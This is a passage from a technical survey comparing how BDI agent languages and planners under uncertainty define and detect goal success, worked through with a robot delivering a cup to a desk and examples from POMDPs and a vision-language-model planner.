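### The same commitments as AgentSpeak patterns

Hübner and colleagues turned these kinds of commitment into patterns that extend the declarative goal pattern. For the cup, the additions are

```
+!on(cup,desk)    : true <- !on(cup,desk).                      // blind
+broken(cup)      : true <- .dropGoal(on(cup,desk), false).     // single-minded
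-wants(owner,cup) : true <- .dropGoal(on(cup,desk), true).      // relativised
```

The blind pattern starts from the variant that tries again after a failure and adds a last-resort plan. When no other plan applies, this plan posts the goal again, so the robot keeps the goal open until some other plan becomes applicable. The single-minded pattern adds a belief that marks the goal as impossible and closes it as a failure. The relativised pattern adds a belief that records why the robot has the goal, and closes the goal as a success when that belief goes. An open-minded agent has all three additions. (The vocabulary is a trap here: Hübner and colleagues call the blind pattern "fanatical", a word that Rao and Georgeff connect with single-minded agents.)

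The AgentSpeak patterns are cruder than the logic's axioms because they test whether a goal is possible using the one belief that the programmer thought of, rather than everything the agent believes. If the cup falls down a lift shaft and the program mentions only broken(cup), the robot keeps trying. The relativised pattern has a similar gap, since its closing plan runs when a belief is removed. If the robot never recorded that its owner wanted the cup, there is no belief to remove, and the goal stays open after the owner leaves.

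The museum robot's night patrol shows how far "success" can drift from the condition that a goal names. The program is short:

```
+night : true <- !patrol.

{ begin rcg("patrol", "night") }
+!patrol : battery_charged <- wander.
{ end }
```

The label `rcg` makes Jason apply the relativised pattern, which puts the test ?patrol after `wander`. Nothing adds the belief "patrol", so the test fails after every round, the retry plan posts the goal again, and the robot keeps patrolling. When the robot removes the belief "night" at dawn, the interpreter closes the goal as achieved.

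A robot that patrolled until dawn did what the museum wanted, but the record of success shows only that the robot stopped believing it was night. If a guard switches on the floodlights at two in the morning and the light sensor reports day, the patrol also ends as a success. If the lights go off again, the robot regains the belief "night", which triggers a new patrol.

The patrol scenario comes from *Goal Representation for BDI Agent Systems* (2005), in which Braubach, Pokahr and colleagues built it in their own framework, Jadex. They made the patrol a "perform goal", which names an activity rather than a condition of the world. A context condition allows the goal to be active only while the robot believes that it is night and that it isn't charging. At dawn Jadex suspends the goal without recording a success, then makes it available again in the evening. This seems the better description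 of a patrol, because a patrol has no end state for the robot to reach.

### GOAL: the check in the definition of a mental state

In GOAL, the programmer doesn't have to add the check. De Boer and colleagues define a mental state as a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩, where Σ holds the agent's beliefs and Γ its goals, and no goal in Γ may follow from Σ. In their logic this becomes the axiom Bφ → ¬Gφ, meaning that an agent that believes φ does not have φ as a goal. For example, a GOAL agent that believes the cup is on the desk cannot also have the goal of putting it there.

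The rule for actions keeps the agent within this definition. De Boer and colleagues write T(a, Σ) for the beliefs that result when an agent with beliefs Σ performs action a. The whole mental state then changes to

⟨ T(a, Σ), Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ : T(a, Σ) ⊨ ψ} ⟩.

After each action, the agent updates its beliefs and automatically deletes every goal that the new beliefs imply. This is blind commitment, though a programmer can also remove goals with an explicit "drop".

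The rule contains only beliefs, goals and actions. A run of the agent is an infinite sequence of mental states linked by actions, and the meaning of a program is the set of such runs. None of these definitions refers to where the cup is. T is a function of only the action and the earlier beliefs, so an action "look at the desk" would produce the same new beliefs whether or not a cup was there. An implementation that used sensors would have to add a way for percepts to change the beliefs.

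The paper's example is an agent that buys two philosophy books online. The programmer specifies that after the agent performs `pay_cart` with a book in the cart, it believes it has bought the book. If the bank declines the card, the agent still adds this belief, because the specification doesn't cover that case. The goal disappears once the agent believes it has bought both books.

GOAL's definitions conflict over what should happen when an agent deletes a belief. The shopping agent's goal is a conjunction, to have bought both books. Another of the paper's axioms makes whatever follows from a goal a goal too, unless the agent already believes it. Suppose the agent believes it has bought the first book, then deletes that belief while the second is still outstanding. The axiom makes the first purchase a goal again. But the rule for actions only removes goals, so applying it literally leaves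 the first purchase out, and the resulting pair of beliefs and goals no longer counts as a mental state. If the agent deletes the belief after closing the whole conjunction, the axiom no longer applies and the goal stays closed.

### CAN and Jadex: separate conditions for success and failure

The language CAN separates the condition that ends a goal from the procedure for pursuing it. A programmer writes Goal(φs, !e, φf), where φs is the success condition, !e calls up the plans, and φf is the failure condition. While the goal is running, a program P built from those plans takes the place of !e. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, give these two rules for an extended version, CANPLAN2:

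```
if B ⊨ φs:   ⟨B, A, Goal(φs, P, φf)⟩  →  ⟨B, A, nil⟩
if B ⊨ φf:   ⟨B, A, Goal(φs, P, φf)⟩  →  ⟨B, A, ?false⟩
```

B is the belief base and A is the list of actions performed so far. If the beliefs imply φs, the goal becomes `nil`, a program with nothing left to do. If they imply φf, the goal becomes a test that cannot succeed, so the plan that needed the goal is blocked and the agent looks for an alternative. The rules give neither condition priority, so a robot with the failure condition broken(cup) that believes a broken cup is on the desk could end its goal as either a success or a failure.

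In CAN, a goal does not end just because its plan finishes. If plan P finishes while the agent's beliefs imply neither the success condition nor the failure condition, the agent starts again from the original set of plans, provided one of them applies. Sardina and Padgham make one exception, for subgoals. For example, an agent that wants to quench its thirst adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda, but the shop has sold out. In an earlier version of the language, the agent might wait for a delivery. In CANPLAN2, it can give up on the soda and buy a bottle of water, because it wanted the soda only to quench its thirst.

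In each cycle, the agent carries out one step of one intention, takes in all the waiting percepts, and then compares its goals with its beliefs. This order avoids a fault in the AgentSpeak pattern, where a belief the agent has already removed can still close a goal through an event left in the queue. However, a false belief that is still uncorrected at the end of the cycle closes the goal at once.

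Sardina and Padgham call an agent single-minded if its beliefs imply neither the success nor the failure condition of any goal it is pursuing, and they prove that such an agent remains single-minded at the end of every cycle. They take this to mean that the agent will never desire goals that are "currently true", but the proof covers only goals the agent currently believes are true. If the robot's goal is to have the cup on the desk, and the cup is already there but the robot has not registered it, the robot keeps the goal and the theorem still holds. Their formal "environment" could not support the stronger reading anyway, because it is a function from the actions performed so far to the inputs the agent receives, and it does not represent the cup itself.

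CANPLAN2 can also look ahead before acting. During this planning, a goal keeps both its success and failure conditions, but the agent cannot restart it after a failed attempt. De Silva's *BDI Agent Reasoning with Guidance from HTN Recipes* describes another possible rule, which ignores the failure condition and replaces Goal(φs, !e, φf) with !e followed by the test ?φs. The declarative pattern ends with the same test, but here it is applied to the beliefs that the planner predicts.

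In Jadex, an achieve goal has a target condition, which the interpreter evaluates against the belief base. When a robot's goal is to dispose of a piece of litter, the target condition is that one of the waste bins the robot knows about contains the litter. As soon as the condition holds, Jadex can stop all plans for the goal and record it as Succeeded. If a failure condition holds, the goal is recorded as Failed. A separate drop condition ends the goal without recording it as either, for example when the wind has blown the litter away before the robot gets there.

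Jadex also has a final state called Unknown, for a goal whose plans ran properly but whose target condition the agent cannot confirm or rule out. For example, a robot's goal could end in this state if its camera broke on the way to the desk. The other languages described here have no such state. In AgentSpeak, the final test fails if the agent doesn't know whether the condition holds, while GOAL and CAN keep the goal open. Unknown ends the goal, but a person or program reading the record can see that someone should check the result.

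### When the agent withdraws the belief

If the robot closes its goal and a later picture shows an empty desk, a system that kept comparing its past goals with its beliefs would resume the delivery. None of these languages does that for an ordinary achievement goal, but most let the programmer set up something similar.

| Goal | What closes it | What reopens it if the belief goes |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak, procedural | Its plan finishes | Nothing |
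| AgentSpeak, declarative pattern | The final test succeeds, or the belief arrives | Nothing, unless the programmer adds the maintenance pattern |
| GOAL | The beliefs imply it | Nothing, except as part of a larger goal that is still open |
| CANPLAN2 | The beliefs imply φs | A motivation rule, if there is one and its condition holds |
| Jadex, achieve goal | The target condition holds in the belief base | A creation condition, if it triggers again |
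| Jadex, maintain goal | Reaching its target only makes it idle | The maintain condition stops holding |

The maintenance pattern of Hübner and colleagues contains the plan `-g : true <- !g`, so losing the belief g creates the goal !g. A motivation rule in CANPLAN2 creates a goal when the agent believes the rule's condition. Sardina and Padgham give the example of an idle robot that adopts the goal of a clean room when it believes the room is dirty. In both cases the agent gets a new goal of the same kind, and the old one still counts as a success.

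A Jadex maintain goal becomes idle when it succeeds instead of ending, so its condition has to be chosen carefully. Braubach and colleagues describe a robot that has to keep its battery above 20 per cent. If that is the only condition, the robot goes to the charger when the level drops below 20 per cent and unplugs itself as soon as the level recovers to 20 per cent. They therefore let the programmer set a stricter target, such as 100 per cent, which the robot has to reach before the goal becomes idle again.

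All these mechanisms depend on the agent noticing its mistake. A robot that never looks at the desk again keeps the belief on(cup,desk), so a rule triggered by losing that belief never applies.

### What a proof about a BDI program covers

Because these languages have exact rules, we can prove things about programs written in them. One method is model checking, in which a tool explores every possible run of a program and reports any that violates a stated property. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applies model checking to the part of an autonomous system that makes decisions and leaves the continuous control of the hardware to a separate analysis. The checker can give the agent any combination of percepts at each step in place of the real surroundings. The properties concern the agent's beliefs, goals and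 actions.

For the cup robot, one such property would be that whenever it closes the goal on(cup,desk) as a success, it believes on(cup,desk) at that moment. The declarative pattern in its published form fails this check, because the event left over from a corrected picture can still close the goal. The empty plan `+?on(cup,desk) : true <- true` fails too. Testing could easily miss both faults, since the first depends on the timing of two pictures and the second on a plan that may never run in a trial.

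If a plan adds on(cup,desk) as a mental note just before the test, the plan passes, because the robot then believes it. The programmer can rule this out with a stricter property that requires the belief to have come from a percept. No property of this kind rules out the pen-holder, because it enters the belief base as a percept like any other.

Proving that the robot will ever finish is harder. A checker that may supply any percepts may never supply one about a cup, and then the robot never believes it has succeeded. A proof of progress therefore needs an assumption about what the agent's actions lead to. De Boer and colleagues prove their shopping agent correct with a logic whose basic statements are all about beliefs and goals, and they rely on the programmer's specification that paying leads the agent to believe it has made the purchase. Rao and Georgeff assume that no intention lasts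 forever. Neither proof covers whether its assumption is true of a real shop or building.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues argue that the agent's choices are the right thing to verify. Nobody has a complete model of the streets, weather and people that an autonomous machine will meet, so a proof that it always succeeds would hold only in a simplified world. A programmer can, however, guarantee that the machine never chooses an action it believes is harmful or gives up a task it believes is unfinished. People judge a pilot in much the same way, by whether the decision was right given what the instruments showed. A proof that allows for any percepts also still holds after someone replaces the camera.

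That last advantage can also be an objection. If the proof holds for any camera, it holds for one that reports a cup in every picture. A robot with that camera would close every delivery as a success before reaching the kitchen, and its owner would get no cup. Its program would still satisfy the verified property that it closes the goal only when it believes the cup is on the desk.

The defence is right about what a programmer can promise, but an owner needs more. The proof does narrow down the source of the remaining errors, because if the robot closes its goal only on a percept of the cup, every false success involves a false percept. The number of false successes depends on the camera and on how often the program consults it. In the earlier example, the robot that took one final picture closed its goal wrongly far less often than the robot that also stopped at any earlier report of a cup.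 Both programs can pass the same check, so choosing between them requires measuring the camera's errors and working out how they affect each program.

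## How do planners under uncertainty define success?

A BDI agent checks its goal against a single list of facts as it runs. A planner has to judge success before acting, when it compares possible plans, and often without knowing the initial state. It therefore needs a definition of a successful plan as well as a test for when to stop. If the planner requires certainty, the definition and the test are equivalent. If it accepts a high probability, they can differ, because that probability may be either the plan's chance of success or the probability the agent assigns to the goal after carrying out the plan.

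### Certainty in every possible state

In conformant planning, the agent is unsure of the starting state or of what its actions will do, and it gets no observations. It still needs a sequence of actions that is certain to reach the goal. Contingent planning adds sensing, so later actions can depend on what the agent observes.

Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing*, describe both kinds with a belief state b that is a set of world states. At the start, b contains every possible initial state. If F(a, s) is the set of states that action a can lead to from state s, then after the action the belief state is

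b_a = { s′ : s′ ∈ F(a, s) for some s ∈ b }.

The agent may take the action only if it is possible in every state in b. Suppose the agent then observes o, and O(s, a) is the set of observations it could receive in state s after action a. It strikes out the states in which it could not have observed o:

b_a^o = { s ∈ b_a : o ∈ O(s, a) }.

The goal G holds in a belief state b, the set of states the planner considers possible, if and only if it holds in every state in b. An action with several possible outcomes can enlarge b, whereas an observation can only shrink it or leave it unchanged.

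A contingent plan is a tree with an action at each node and a branch for each possible observation. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) counts such a tree as a solution if following it from every possible initial state leads to a state in which the goal G holds. This definition mentions only world states, but the main loop of the paper's planner, SDR, runs until G holds in every state of the current belief state.

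The two conditions are equivalent because the agent chooses its branch using only its observations. The belief state at the end of a branch contains exactly the final states of the initial states that would have led the agent down that branch. So every initial state leads to a final state that satisfies G if and only if every state in every final belief state satisfies G.

### The cup in one of two rooms

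Suppose the robot is standing at the desk and the cup is either in the kitchen or in the lounge. Write K, L and D for the states in which the cup is in the kitchen, in the lounge and on the desk. The robot has three actions:

- `fetch(kitchen)` turns K into D and changes nothing in the other two states.
- `fetch(lounge)` turns L into D and changes nothing in the other two states.
- `look` reports, without error, whether a cup is on the desk.

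The robot returns to the desk after each trip, and it cannot tell during a trip whether it has picked anything up. Without looking, it can still solve the problem by visiting both rooms:

```
{K, L}  -- fetch(kitchen) -->  {D, L}  -- fetch(lounge) -->  {D}
```

This is a conformant solution. If the cup was in the kitchen, the second trip is pointless but does no harm. With `look`, the robot can avoid it:

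```
{K, L}
  └─ fetch(kitchen)  →  {D, L}
       └─ look
            ├─ cup      →  {D}   stop
            └─ no cup   →  {L}
                 └─ fetch(lounge)  →  {D}   stop
```

Now suppose the plan is only `fetch(kitchen)` and the cup was in the kitchen. The cup ends up on the desk, as the owner asked. The plan still isn't a solution, because the robot's belief state is {D, L} and the goal fails in L. From another starting state that the robot could not have ruled out, the same plan leaves the desk empty. A robot running SDR's loop would go to the lounge even though the cup was already on the desk. Any test against beliefs allows this kind of needless work.

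Adding "if the cup is on the desk, stop; otherwise fetch it from the lounge" would not repair the plan, because the robot, unlike someone watching the desk, cannot tell whether the cup is there. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, excludes such plans with a uniformity condition, which requires a policy to make the same choice in any two states that the agent cannot tell apart. The robot cannot tell D from L after the first trip, so a policy that stops in D must also stop in L. In a legal plan, the condition is "if the robot *knows* that the cup is on the desk", which can be true only after the robot looks.

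In Bolander's own example, a father has to collect a birthday present from one of two post offices. He could go to one office, try to pick up the present, and wrap it if he has it. This plan is a weak solution, meaning it might succeed. A strong solution succeeds in every case the father considers possible. The trip to the kitchen is also a weak solution.

Weak solutions can be useful. If the lounge is locked, no strong solution exists, but the robot may still find a cup in the kitchen. SDR picks one state at random from the belief state and plans as if every observation will turn out as it would from that state, so whether it tries the kitchen depends on chance. The plan must still reach a belief state in which the goal holds in every state. If SDR picks K, it finds the plan "fetch from the kitchen, then look", because it assumes that looking will show a cup and so rule out L. The robot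 carries out the plan and gives up only if the desk turns out to be empty. If SDR picks L, it finds no plan and reports failure before the robot moves.

The set of possible states can become very large, since every uncertain yes-or-no fact can double it. Bonet and Geffner prove that deciding whether a run has reached the goal is NP-hard and coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. SDR therefore stores only the initial belief state and the history of actions and observations, and works backwards through that history when it needs to check the goal. After the trip to the kitchen, the desk can be empty only if the cup started in the lounge. The initial belief state allows that, so the robot cannot stop. After both trips, the desk can be empty only if the cup started in neither room, which the initial belief state excludes.

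### Planning on what the agent knows

A planner can also leave out the possible states and store the agent's knowledge directly. Petrick and Bacchus, in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, built a planner called PKS that keeps four databases:

| Database | What it contains |
|---|---|
| K_f | Facts that the agent knows to be true or knows to be false |
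| K_w | Facts whose truth or falsity the agent will know by the time it acts |
| K_v | Quantities whose value the agent will know by then |
| K_x | Lists of facts of which exactly one is true |

The programmer describes each action by the changes it makes to these databases. The goal is a set of queries about them, such as K(on(cup,desk)), which is true if the agent knows that the cup is on the desk. A plan succeeds if every query has the right answer at the end of every branch.

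For the two-room problem, K_x would initially contain (in(cup,kitchen) | in(cup,lounge)). If the robot can also look into the kitchen, that action adds in(cup,kitchen) to K_w, because the planner cannot predict whether the cup is there but knows the robot will find out. The planner can then branch on the answer. If the cup is in the kitchen, fetching it adds on(cup,desk) to K_f. If it isn't, K_x leaves only the lounge, and the robot fetches the cup from there. Both branches end with K(on(cup,desk)).

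PKS has trouble with the blind plan of visiting both rooms. The natural description of `fetch(kitchen)` is "if the agent knows that the cup is in the kitchen, add on(cup,desk)". The robot never knows which room the cup is in, so neither trip adds on(cup,desk), and the query still fails after both. A planner that works with sets of states finds this plan because it follows each starting state separately. Petrick and Bacchus accept that PKS cannot handle problems that need this case-by-case reasoning.

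Knowledge-based planners such as PKS gain speed over planners that track sets of possible states. In a standard puzzle, one of several packages contains a bomb, and the agent can disarm a package by dunking it in a toilet. Each dunk clogs the toilet until the agent flushes it. With 100 packages and 60 toilets, any of which might be clogged at the start, a set-based planner faces more than 2⁶⁰ initial states, while PKS found a plan in under 12 seconds on a computer from around 2002. The plan dunks every package. If the bomb was in the first package, one dunk makes them all safe, but the goal is to *know* that every package is safe, so the agent still dunks the other 99.

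Bolander keeps the possible states, which he calls worlds, and adds information about what the robot will know. He argues that plain sets mix up two kinds of uncertainty. After `fetch(kitchen)`, the robot's belief state is {D, L}, and the robot won't know which state it is in. If the planner considers adding a look, the robot will find out, but the set is still {D, L} because the planner can't predict what the robot will see and has to prepare for both.

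Bolander's remedy comes from dynamic epistemic logic, a logic of how events change what agents know. He links any two worlds that the agent won't be able to tell apart when it acts. An action is a set of possible events, with links between those the agent can't distinguish. To apply an action, the planner pairs each world with each event that could happen in it. It links two pairs only if their worlds are linked and their events are linked, counting each world and each event as linked to itself. Looking at the desk consists of the events "a cup appears" and "no cup appears", which aren't linked, so it removes the link between D and L but leaves both in the plan.

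The logic can also describe a lucky success exactly. In a run where the cup was in the kitchen and the robot has not looked, the actual world satisfies

on(cup, desk) ∧ ¬K on(cup, desk).

An outside observer can verify the first half, but the robot plans from its own perspective, where it is true in only one of two linked worlds.

### A threshold for the plan

With unreliable grippers and cameras, a planner that insists on success in every possible state would refuse most jobs. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, replaced certainty with a threshold chosen by the user. Their planner, BURIDAN, starts from a probability distribution over initial states and a description of how likely each effect of each action is. A sequence of actions is a solution if

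P(G | initial distribution, actions) ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold.

In their example, a robot has to pick up a block, and the threshold is 0.9. Its gripper is dry with probability 0.7. A dry gripper picks up the block 95 per cent of the time and a wet one only half the time, so trying at once succeeds with probability

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815,

which is too low. The robot can first try to dry its gripper, which works 80 per cent of the time. The gripper is then dry with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and the plan succeeds with probability

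0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.923.

BURIDAN accepts this plan.

Under this definition, the lucky plan can be a solution. If the cup is in the kitchen with probability 0.7, then `fetch(kitchen)` alone solves the problem for any threshold up to 0.7. At a threshold of 0, even doing nothing is a solution. At a threshold of 1, the plan must work from every starting state with nonzero probability, as in conformant planning.

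The definition uses the probability that the block is in the gripper, regardless of what the robot later believes. The planner calculates this probability before the robot moves. BURIDAN's plans contain no branches, so the robot carries out the sequence and stops at the end, much as an AgentSpeak agent does with a procedural goal. If the model is accurate, the robot stops without the block in 7.7 per cent of runs, and it cannot tell from the plan which runs those are.

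### Why a reward for believing is still a reward for the world

The standard model for acting on noisy observations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling (1998) defines it with a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after a leads to s′. A reward function R(s, a) gives the value of taking action a in state s, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

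The belief state b is now a probability distribution, and b(s) is the probability of state s. After taking action a and observing o, the agent revises it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum is the predicted probability that the action led to a given state, the factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the agent was likely to observe o, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

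Kaelbling illustrates the rule with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the other three and would recognise the goal if it reached it. Moving east works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the agent west, unless a wall stops it. If the agent moves east once and doesn't see the goal, the probabilities of the four squares, from west to east, are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second such move they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the agent has learned that it is probably at the eastern end without ever seeing the goal.

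For the cup robot, suppose again that a delivery works nine times in ten and that the camera errs 5 per cent of the time in each direction. After the delivery, the robot gives a probability of 0.90 to the cup being on the desk. If it takes a picture and the software reports a cup, this rises to

0.95 × 0.90 / 0.86 = 0.994.

If the software reports no cup, it falls to 0.05 × 0.90 / 0.14 = 0.32.

A POMDP planner chooses actions by their value in a belief state, so it needs a reward for belief states. The usual one is

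ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a).

Kaelbling concedes that this looks odd, since the agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". She answers that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of its actions and sensors, so b(s) is the true probability of being in state s given everything the agent has done and observed, and ρ is its true expected reward.

To see why the agent gains nothing from the belief as such, average the new belief over all the observations it might make. Multiplying b′(s′) by Pr(o | a, b) cancels the denominator, which leaves

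Σₒ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

because in any state the probabilities of the possible observations add up to 1. The observation function has dropped out. What remains is the agent's prediction of where its action leads, and no choice of sensor can change that.

In the cup example, let the reward be 1 if the cup is on the desk at the end and 0 otherwise. After the delivery, the robot's expected reward is 0.90. Taking a picture will raise it to 0.994 with probability 0.86 or lower it to 0.32 with probability 0.14. If the robot does nothing with the picture, the average is still 0.86 × 0.994 + 0.14 × 0.32 = 0.90, so taking it adds no expected reward.

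The picture becomes valuable if the robot acts on it. Suppose that it makes another trip whenever the software reports no cup, that this trip also works nine times in ten, and that a cup already on the desk stays there. The final probability is

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.9855.

The first term covers the runs in which the first delivery succeeded. The second covers those in which it failed, the camera reported the failure, and the second trip succeeded. The robot makes the extra trip in only 14 per cent of runs. Kaelbling connects this to the "value of information", which says that an agent should make an observation only if the gain from acting on it outweighs the resources the observation uses.

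### Goals about the belief itself

A POMDP of this kind measures only how much reward the agent collects, so the agent never reaches a point where it has succeeded. People usually want a robot to finish its errand, and some versions of the POMDP do include a goal. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Blumenthal and Shani, 2023) uses one in which the agent stops when it reaches a "goal belief", which gives the goal states a total probability of exactly 1. The best policy reaches a goal belief in the fewest steps on average.

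No number of pictures from the robot's camera can make it certain that there is a cup on the desk. One report of a cup brings the probability to 0.994, and a second, independent one brings it to 0.9997. Blumenthal and Shani can express a noisy sensor in their model by treating it as a light that the agent sees perfectly but that comes on unreliably. The agent then observes the light exactly but is still uncertain about the cup, so a robot that needed certainty would never stop taking pictures.

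*Integrated task and motion planning in belief space*, by Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, uses goals that don't require certainty. One is "With probability greater than 0.95, the cup is in the cupboard", written as BIn(cup, cupboard, 0.05), where 0.05 is the allowed probability that the cup is elsewhere. Their planner describes actions by their effects on the robot's belief. It makes a plan without branches, using a simplified model in which each action has a definite result. The robot carries out the plan and makes a new one if something unexpected happens. They ran the method in simulation and on a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels.

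If the cup robot has to believe with a probability above 0.95 that the cup is on the desk, the delivery alone does not meet its goal, but a delivery followed by a report of a cup does. The picture has become a step towards the goal, although it does nothing to the cup. A threshold of 0.95 on the plan works differently. BURIDAN doesn't build plans with branches, but its criterion applies to them just as well, and so the same three plans can be judged by each definition:

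| Definition of success | Deliver and stop | Deliver, look, stop | Deliver, look, try again if no cup reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Plan works with probability at least 0.95 | Fails (0.90) | Fails (0.90) | Succeeds (0.9855) |
| Expected reward | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9855, less the cost of extra trips |
| Final belief above 0.95 | Not met (0.90) | Met in 86% of runs (0.994) | Met in 86% of runs; otherwise 0.93, so the robot must look again |

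A threshold on the plan limits how often the robot fails across all its runs, but it lets the robot end any single run without knowing whether it succeeded. A threshold on the final belief stops the robot from declaring the goal achieved on weak evidence. If the threshold is 95% and the robot's probabilities are right, at most one in twenty of the goals it declares achieved is a false success. But this threshold alone doesn't limit how many runs never reach the required belief.

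Kaelbling, LaGrassa and Lozano-Pérez (2021), in *Specifying and achieving goals in open uncertain robot-manipulation domains*, begin from the observation that the goals people give to robots are generally states of the world, and then translate them into belief space. They write B(φ, p) for the condition that the robot gives φ a probability of at least p. Their example is an order for a heavy green can on the desk:

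∃o. B(Den(heavy green can, o), 0.9) ∧ B(On(o, desk), 0.9).

There must be some object o that the robot believes fits the description and believes is on the desk, each with probability at least 0.9.

The robot knows of one green object that is probably a can, but doesn't know its weight. It moves a box out of the way, picks up the can and measures its weight as 100 grams, but "heavy" means at least 400 grams. No other object it knows of is likely to fit the goal, so it makes a new plan that starts by searching a part of the room it hasn't seen. The same planner handles weighing, searching, lifting and placing because all of these actions change the robot's belief.

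In this translation, each condition has its own threshold, so the owner's order as a whole can be less certain than either number suggests. Two conditions that each have a probability of 0.9 may both hold with a probability of only 0.8. The planner also gives each step a cost of −log p, where p is the chance that the step has the outcome the plan needs. Adding these costs amounts to multiplying the chances, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to achieve the goal. Since the goal is now a belief, the robot chooses the plan most likely to lead it to hold that belief.

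### Letting a vision-language model fill in the beliefs

All these planners need a way to turn sensor readings into beliefs, which engineers long had to build by hand for each task. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about pictures. Its system, BKLVA, returns to planning without probabilities. Each fact, such as "the cup is empty", is known to be true, known to be false, or unknown. The goal is a logical formula that must be true in the final belief.

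A language model first translates the owner's request into such a formula. The system then repeats a cycle until its belief satisfies the formula or the planner finds no way to get there:

1. The robot takes pictures, and one model locates the objects in them.
2. GPT-4o answers questions about those objects, and the system updates every fact that the model is confident about.
3. A standard planner, Fast Downward, looks for a plan from the current belief to the goal.
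4. The robot carries out the next action. If the result differs from what the plan assumed, the system makes a new plan.

GPT-4o is prompted with two questions about a fact, whether it is known to be true and whether it is known to be false. The prompt tells GPT-4o to answer only yes or no, and to answer no if it is unsure. A fact is unknown if both answers are no.

Fast Downward can't handle actions with uncertain results, so Zhao and colleagues split each observation into two actions. For example, looking into a drawer becomes one action in which the robot finds it empty and another in which it finds something inside. The planner picks whichever suits the plan, which they call an "optimistic" simplification. If the robot looks into the real drawer and gets the other result, the system replans.

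The tests of BKLVA covered three tasks in a simulated environment made of real photographs, with ten runs per task. In the first, every cup was in plain view and had to go into a box. In the second, the robot had to open a drawer and clear out whatever it found. In the third, sealed boxes were hidden in a cabinet, and the robot had to weigh them to find and discard the empty ones, which took at least 14 steps. The rival systems also used GPT-4o, but a model chose their actions instead of a planner.

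| System | Cups in view | Drawer | Sealed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model chooses actions from the pictures | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Model describes the pictures, language model plans | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Model labels the facts, language model plans | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| BKLVA | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Ten runs are few, but 8 successes against 1, and 7 against 0, leave little doubt about which system did better. The rivals often repeated actions or made unnecessary checks when everything was in view. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current one would do without a planner. BKLVA wasn't always efficient either. On a measure that gives 1 for success by the shortest route and 0 for failure, it averaged 1.00 with the cups, 0.32 with the drawer and 0.46 with the boxes.

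Zhao and colleagues also ran the system on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm and six cameras. Three cups stood on two tables, and the robot had to throw away the empty ones. It could not tell from the front which cups were empty, so it moved its arm camera above each one and looked in. The researchers present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

The success percentages for the simulated tasks count runs in which the environment reached a goal state. Runs failed by exceeding a step limit, entering a forbidden state or getting stuck. No separate category covers runs that stopped because the system's belief satisfied the goal when the environment did not, so the results don't show how common these false successes were.

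Zhao and colleagues translate "move any objects in the drawer to the bin" as ∀x.InBin(x), or "every object is in the bin". If x covers only the objects the robot has found so far, a robot that has not opened the drawer and knows of no objects has already met this goal. In their illustrated example, the goal also requires the robot to know that the drawer is empty, which forces it to open the drawer. Whether the robot counts the drawer as empty depends on GPT-4o's answer. One of the prompts suggests that a container is empty if only a single colour is visible inside, so GPT-4o might wrongly judge a white mug full of milk to be empty.

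When planning, the system assumes that perception is perfectly accurate. Zhao and colleagues rely on replanning to handle mistaken observations, but the system replans only if an observation contradicts the current plan or reveals a new object. Suppose the plan assumes that a drawer will be empty, and GPT-4o misses a block at the back. The observation matches the plan, so the system does not replan. It also won't plan a second look, because an observation action is available only while the fact is unknown, and a known fact never becomes unknown again. A later picture that happens to show the block could still correct the belief if the robot has more to do. But if the empty drawer was the last condition of the goal, the system has already stopped and reported success.

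## When does a believed success guarantee a real one?

The robot that overlooks a block in the drawer has ruled out the drawer's actual contents. A planner that checks its goal in every state it considers possible (its belief state) won't mistakenly conclude that it has succeeded, as long as the actual state is always among them. The guarantee therefore depends on what could cause the planner to exclude the actual state.

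### Keeping the actual state in the set

Let sₜ be the actual world state after t steps and bₜ the robot's belief state at that moment, here a set of world states. Three conditions together keep sₜ inside bₜ:

1. The starting set is right: s₀ is in b₀.
2. The action model is complete: whenever the robot takes action a in state s, the state that really results is in F(a, s), the set of results the model allows.
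3. The sensor model is complete: whenever action a has led to state s′ and the robot then observes o, that observation is in O(s′, a), the set of observations the model allows.

The proof is by induction. At the start, s₀ is in b₀. Now suppose that sₜ is in bₜ and the robot takes action a. Because the action model is complete, the next actual state sₜ₊₁ is in F(a, sₜ). The robot's update collects the possible results of a from every state in bₜ, including sₜ, so the collection contains sₜ₊₁. The robot then observes o and removes every state in which it could not have observed o. Because the sensor model is complete, sₜ₊₁ remains and belongs to bₜ₊₁. The actual state sₜ is therefore in bₜ at every step, so if the goal G holds throughout bₜ, it also holds in sₜ.

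The models have to include everything that can happen, but they may also include things that never do. These extra possibilities can't cause a false success, though they may keep the robot working long after the cup has reached the desk.

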